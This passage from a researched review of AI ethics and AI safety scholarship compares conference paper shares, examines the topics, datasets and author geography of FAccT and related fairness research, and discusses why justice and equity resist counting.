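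There is weaker evidence for distraction in the literal sense of safety replacing ethics. At the seven general conferences, ethics made up about 4.1% of papers in 2020–24 and 4.2% in 2025, while safety's share rose sharply. The ethics share had been slightly higher shortly before 2025, but its decline was far smaller than the growth in safety. Ethics might have grown more without the competition, and paper counts don't measure how money and jobs were divided.

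Warnings about catastrophic AI risk don't seem to distract the public from present harms either. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislators and funders may behave differently because they have to choose between priorities.

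The charge also fits conference research less well than public debate. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found are about interpretability, attacks on models to find their weak points, and alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming models, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or keeping control of a system that resists. The total amount of such work must be larger, because safety researchers also publish a good deal on their own websites and blogs, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out.

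### Is ethics too hard to act on?

Engineers, in turn, complain that ethics is too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

This argument is mostly wrong about AI ethics at these conferences, whatever its force against calls for "justice". Silva and Oduro found that 68.5% of ethics papers use automated metrics, the same kind of evidence that engineers use in their other work. About one in ten studies people, and one in twenty audits a system. An engineer who finds ethics too vague has probably been reading the critics of formal fairness rather than the much larger formal literature they criticise.

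Safety papers are even easier to act on in this sense, since 94% of them use automated metrics. But improving a metric is useful only if it measures the right thing. Some safety researchers have complained of "safetywashing", in which higher scores on a benchmark that mainly measures a model's general ability pass for progress in safety. Ethics researchers had run into the same problem with fairness metrics several years earlier.

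Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think AI ethics and AI safety researchers should stop trying to convert each other and work on the problems they share, such as opaque models, bad benchmarks and gaps in regulation. When a model is opaque, an ethics researcher wants someone refused a loan to get a reason she can use, and a safety researcher wants to know what the model is computing. Neither can be sure that an explanation is true without the other's methods. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model could pass only by resisting misuse and treating groups fairly at the same time.

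A practical reason to try this is that separate fairness and safety teams at a laboratory may undo each other's work. Stanford HAI reports that in recent studies, training a model to do better on one dimension of responsible AI consistently made it worse on others. Gains in privacy, for example, reduced fairness.

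## Within the specialist conferences, which topics and whose problems get studied?

Counts of whole fields group FAccT papers on error rates with FAccT papers on police surveillance. Several teams have looked more closely at what the papers are about, whose data they use and who writes them. The most detailed readings cover 2018 to 2022, before chatbots changed the topics researchers study.

### What FAccT papers are about

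*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) collected the conference's 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, including 38 extended abstracts. Two of the researchers coded the full texts, assigning each paper every topic that applied.

| Topic | Share of papers | Most common subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | Discrimination between groups |
| Transparency | 26% | Explanations that people can understand |
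| Accountability | 26% | Professional codes and industry standards |
| Long-term social impact | 17% | Trust and disinformation |
| Other topics, such as privacy | 31% | |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can count towards more than one topic. An audit of a bank's error rates, for example, might count towards both fairness and accountability.

Most of the accountability papers concerned self-governance, proposing auditing tools or industry standards that a company could adopt on its own. Few dealt with regulation or how to enforce it. In Bovens's terms, researchers offered plenty of advice to the actor, which has to explain its conduct, but little to the forum, which judges it. Wieringa had found much the same gap in the literature up to 2018. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few examined whether the procedure was fair, for instance whether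 a refused borrower could contest the decision.

Laufer and colleagues also report that accountability became more prominent every year. This finding comes from a topic model they ran on the full-length papers, not from the hand coding. The yearly figures measure how far each topic was above or below its own four-year average, so they show the direction of change but not how many more papers covered the topic.

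The same team emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied (6.5%). Thirty-six answered a question about which values the conference should address beyond the three in its name. Some wanted it to take a broader view of equity and justice, including the role of power and capitalism, and to give more room to non-Western values. Others had the opposite complaint, and one was shocked by the disdain people showed for engineers. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Too few people replied to show how common these views were.

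The 69% share for fairness dates from earlier years. FAccT's breakdown of its 2026 programme gives each paper one main area, and evaluation was by far the largest. A paper testing a chatbot for racial bias would count as fairness under the older scheme but might count as evaluation under the newer one, so the two sets of figures can't show whether interest in fairness has fallen.

Newer studies of papers from the two conferences had other purposes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the FAccT and AIES papers in their collection, which runs to July 2025, assigning each up to three categories from a list of risks and remedies. One of them did all the labelling, from titles and abstracts. They designed the scheme to compare ethics with safety, and found that almost only the ethics papers addressed injustice and the lack of recourse against a decision. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) includes FAccT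 papers up to 2025, but only to study how people label data.

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a topic model on 235 FAccT and AIES papers containing the word "trustworthiness". They found that accountability and explanation had recently become more prominent, while ethics and norms had declined. This result agrees with the earlier trend in accountability and is the closest we have to an update, but papers that use the word "trustworthiness" may not be typical.

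Outside the specialist conferences, research still emphasizes comparisons between groups. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 software engineering studies, with searches updated in September 2025. It found that group fairness still received much more attention than individual fairness, and that few studies involved collaboration with industry.

### Three datasets and one country

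Fairness researchers often test their methods on records that somebody else collected. Laufer and colleagues found 75 papers that used an off-the-shelf dataset, and three datasets were especially common:

- Adult (14 papers) contains US census records from 1994. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS (13 papers) is ProPublica's data from Broward County.
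- German Credit (8 papers) describes 1,000 people in Germany and classes each as a good or bad credit risk.

Only 23 of the 224 papers used original data about the world. Researchers have a good reason to share datasets, since they can compare two methods properly only by running both on the same records. But they then all work with any faults in those records, such as the mistake in ProPublica's two-year file.

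In *WEIRD FAccTs* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined where the people in the data came from. They reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 128 that studied people and made clear which countries those people were from. For comparison, they used an earlier study of CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction.

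| Countries of the people studied | FAccT (128 papers) | CHI (1,076 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Western only | 84% | 76% |
| Non-Western only | 7% | 18% |
| Both | 9% | 6% |

In 63% of the FAccT papers, all the people studied came from the United States. Few of them were participants in the ordinary sense, because 90 of the 128 papers used only existing datasets. Septiandri and colleagues counted the people in a dataset again each time a paper used it, so the 1,000 people in German Credit became 13,000. This helps to explain their finding that Americans made up 93.6% of all participants. The table gives shares of papers, so one huge dataset cannot dominate them in the same way.

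The analysis behind the 84% figure left out another 98 papers that used data, some because the data did not concern people and others because it was unclear how many people were included or which countries they came from. The excluded data included collections of faces from several countries, so a complete count might be less Western. The figure also depends on the definition of "Western", which follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington in placing Japan and South Korea outside the West. By schooling, national income and political rights, the countries in FAccT papers were less skewed than those in CHI papers, and the team could not explain why.

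Septiandri and colleagues recommend collecting new data in neglected countries. Datasets that authors had collected themselves looked slightly less Western, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best argument for the recommendation is that nobody can study Nepali borrowers with the Adult dataset.

Researchers still cite the 84% figure for FAccT. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a history of a conference on social media research, compares it with 37% for that conference. The FAccT figure may be out of date, because the conference has grown since 2022 and many researchers now test language models with prompts they write themselves. Nobody seems to have published a newer one.

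### Real cases and abstract ones

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) measured how many of 526 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2021 discussed fairness at length without mentioning anyone whom a system had treated unfairly. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections and scored it on three scales.

| Scale | Question | Possible scores |
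|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Does the paper deal with a real application, or with particular people or cultures? | Concrete, abstract |
| Disparity | How far does it deal with an algorithm's unequal effects? | Strong, medium, weak, agnostic (no mention of effects on people), inadequate (naive or harmful) |
| Explicitness | Does it name the groups affected? | Explicit, implicit |

They used the third scale only for papers with a strong, medium or weak score on the second. An audit showing that a particular bank refuses creditworthy immigrants would be rated concrete, strong and explicit. A proof that two fairness criteria conflict, without reference to any application, would be rated abstract and probably agnostic.

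| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, both conferences | 41% | 59% |
| Concrete, AIES | 38% | 64% |
| Concrete, FAccT | 56% | 54% |
| Agnostic, both conferences | 61% | 29% |
| Agnostic, AIES | 70% | 34% |
| Agnostic, FAccT | 12% | 22% |
| Medium or strong on disparity, both conferences | 12% | 37% |

Across the conferences combined, real cases and unequal effects received much more attention in 2021 than in 2018. Almost all of the change came from AIES, whose 2018 programme was very abstract. FAccT was no more concrete in 2021 than in 2018, but its 2018 figures are based on only about 16 papers, and its share of agnostic papers fell from 32% in 2019 to 22% in 2021.

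Papers that concentrated on disparities usually named the people affected. Among the strong papers, 89% did so explicitly, compared with 76% of the medium ones and under 40% of the weak ones. Race and gender were by far the most common characteristics.

Birhane and colleagues also looked closely at papers that cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Many used the records to test ways of making fairer predictions, without addressing why the police arrest some people more readily than others or whether a better score would help defendants at all. Among the exceptions, one paper examined racial bias in arrest data, and another described an auditing toolkit that researchers had designed with help from community organisers.

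Two people independently scored 91% of the papers and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.9 on every scale. This is good evidence that they understood the scales in the same way, but it does not show that concrete papers are better than abstract ones. Birhane and colleagues argue separately that they are, because abstraction lets researchers overlook the person behind each data point, and only people whom algorithms do not harm are in a position to do that. However, the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues is very abstract, and it limits what every court and lender can promise.

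"Inadequate" is the most disputable score. One paper that received it came from a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office to predict who would be arrested again, so that social services could be ready for them. Birhane and colleagues objected that the researchers had hardly considered the point of view of the people arrested or the racism of the system the project served. A reader who cared most about whether those people got help might have scored the paper differently.

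This study is also becoming dated. The trend was towards concrete work, and the growth of evaluation at FAccT may have continued it, but testing a chatbot on invented prompts is not obviously more concrete than testing a classifier on the Adult dataset.

### Who writes the papers

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) studies the researchers who work on AI bias. It draws on 692 papers from five databases, the FAccT proceedings and two tools that suggest related papers. Apart from *Fairness Through Awareness*, the papers date from 2015 to partway through 2026. Nearly half (319) concern general methods for measuring and reducing bias. Another 151 concern language models and language technology, 115 health, 69 recommender systems and 38 data in the form of networks.

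Annual output rose from 53 papers in 2021 to 145 in 2023 and 156 in 2025. Papers on general fairness and language technology account for most of the rise after 2022, while the rate of work on health stayed steady. Shrestha and colleagues link the rise to the spread of large language models. That explanation fits the papers on language models more obviously than the general ones.

The near-standstill after 2023 is harder to believe. Over the same two years, the AI Index's count of fairness papers at six conferences roughly doubled, to 462. Shrestha and colleagues' collection is clearly a sample, and tools that suggest papers through citations may miss recent work with few citations.

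The first author was based in the United States for 337 papers (48.7%), in China for 51, in the United Kingdom for 47 and in Germany for 39. First authors have usually done most of the work, but theorists often list names alphabetically. *Fairness Through Awareness*, for example, lists Cynthia Dwork first, which is consistent with either custom.

Shrestha and colleagues sum up the imbalance with a Gini coefficient, a number that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if every country has the same number of papers and approaches 1 if a single country has them all. Suppose four countries have 70, 10, 10 and 10 papers:

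1. Pick two countries at random, allowing the same one twice. On average, their totals differ by 22.5 papers.
2. Divide by twice the average number of papers per country, which is 2 × 25 = 50.
3. The Gini coefficient is 22.5 ÷ 50 = 0.45.

The Gini coefficient for first-authored papers across the 52 countries in the collection is 0.78. This is high, but perfect equality is a strange benchmark, since it would require Iceland to produce as many papers as India. The coefficient also depends on which countries are included. Adding the 140 or so with no papers would raise it to about 0.94. A more useful comparison would be the same figure for AI research in general, which would show whether work on bias is unusually concentrated.

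Google is the most prominent company in the collection. In papers on general fairness, it has 18.6% of the author affiliations, more than any university, but only 9.6% of the first authors, behind Carnegie Mellon (15.8%) and Cornell (10.5%). Shrestha and colleagues conclude that companies take part in many collaborations but universities more often lead them.

These percentages appear to be shares of the leading institutions' output, not of all papers. In the work on network data, for example, the University of Virginia has 75% of the first authors and Oxford the other 25%, yet the country figures include 10.5% each for China and Germany. The three first-author percentages in general fairness fit 11, 18 and 12 papers out of 114, although the subject has 319 papers. If that reading is right, Google led only about 3% of the 319. The larger figure also counts each author separately, so big teams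 push it up. Neither figure measures whether Google influenced what its employees' co-authors concluded, which is the concern in the corporate capture argument.

### How much of the concentration comes from the search?

Some of the American lead comes from how the team searched. The databases over-represent English-language publications from richer countries, the conference added to the search was FAccT, and following citations leads to papers that are already well known. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell gaps in the databases from gaps in the research, but they doubt that a wider search would reverse the pattern.

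National shares also depend on which subjects a collection covers. American first authors wrote 58.3% of the general fairness papers and Chinese first authors 1.3%, but the Chinese share rose to 17.2% for language technology. A collection with more papers on language models would therefore have a smaller share of American first authors. The AI Index, which also counts privacy and security, put China ahead for 2025, though its country figures are doubtful.

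Excluding papers on general fairness, about 40% of the remaining 373 had a first author in the United States and 13% in China. The United States still leads, at least within these databases, though the choice of subjects makes its lead look bigger.

American dominance of general fairness research might matter more than dominance of a single application, because researchers in health or hiring borrow their definitions and tests from the general work. For example, an audit that used American racial categories could pass a Nepali lender that discriminated by caste. Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work in Nepal, cite earlier research that found forms of language model bias there that standard tests did not fully capture. They acknowledge that their data on authors do not show that methods from a few countries work worse elsewhere. Showing this would require testing the methods in those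 places.

### Why nobody can count justice

A search for a single word can return papers that use it in incompatible ways. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers 202 papers, found by September 2023, with words such as "equity" or "inequitable" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 141 came from human–computer interaction and 61 from fairness conferences, mostly FAccT. Only 54 papers (27%) defined equity, and the definitions fell into three groups.

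| Basis of equity | Example in the review | What it might mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Food donations go to those who need them most | The cheapest loans go to the poorest applicants |
| Contribution | Rewards match the amount or quality of work | The cheapest loans go to those with the best repayment records |
| Equality | A system produces equal statistics for every group | Immigrants and native-born applicants get loans at the same rate |

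A bank that adopted any one of these policies could violate the other two. The 202 papers were counted because they use a word, which some mention only in passing. About 40% of the fairness papers defined it, compared with 21% of those in human–computer interaction. Only six of more than 800 authors had papers in both groups.

Justice is even harder to measure, because Laufer and colleagues had no code for it as a topic. Their list includes the criminal justice system as an area of application, and "models from historically marginalized perspectives" as a kind of accountability. Different readers could put a paper on structural injustice in lending under fairness, accountability or social impact. Birhane and colleagues' disparity scale comes closer to measuring justice, but a paper that only compared error rates by race could score "strong".

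Searching titles would not solve the problem. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) searched for seven word fragments, including "fair", "bias", "equal" and "disparate", and checked the matches by hand. This list finds "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", which the list used by Prates and colleagues does not, but it would miss "Algorithmic Reproductive Justice". Adding "justice" would catch that paper, but also any title containing "criminal justice", regardless of the author's views on justice.

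Scholars disagree about what counts as justice, as the title of *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) suggests. Kim and colleagues describe one scheme that divides social justice into recognition, reciprocity, enablement, distribution, accountability and transformation. Under that scheme, every paper on accountability is also a paper on justice. Someone who took justice to mean only the distribution of benefits and burdens would exclude most of those papers and include many on fairness metrics instead. Counts of justice papers in the same FAccT programme could therefore differ widely depending on the definition used.
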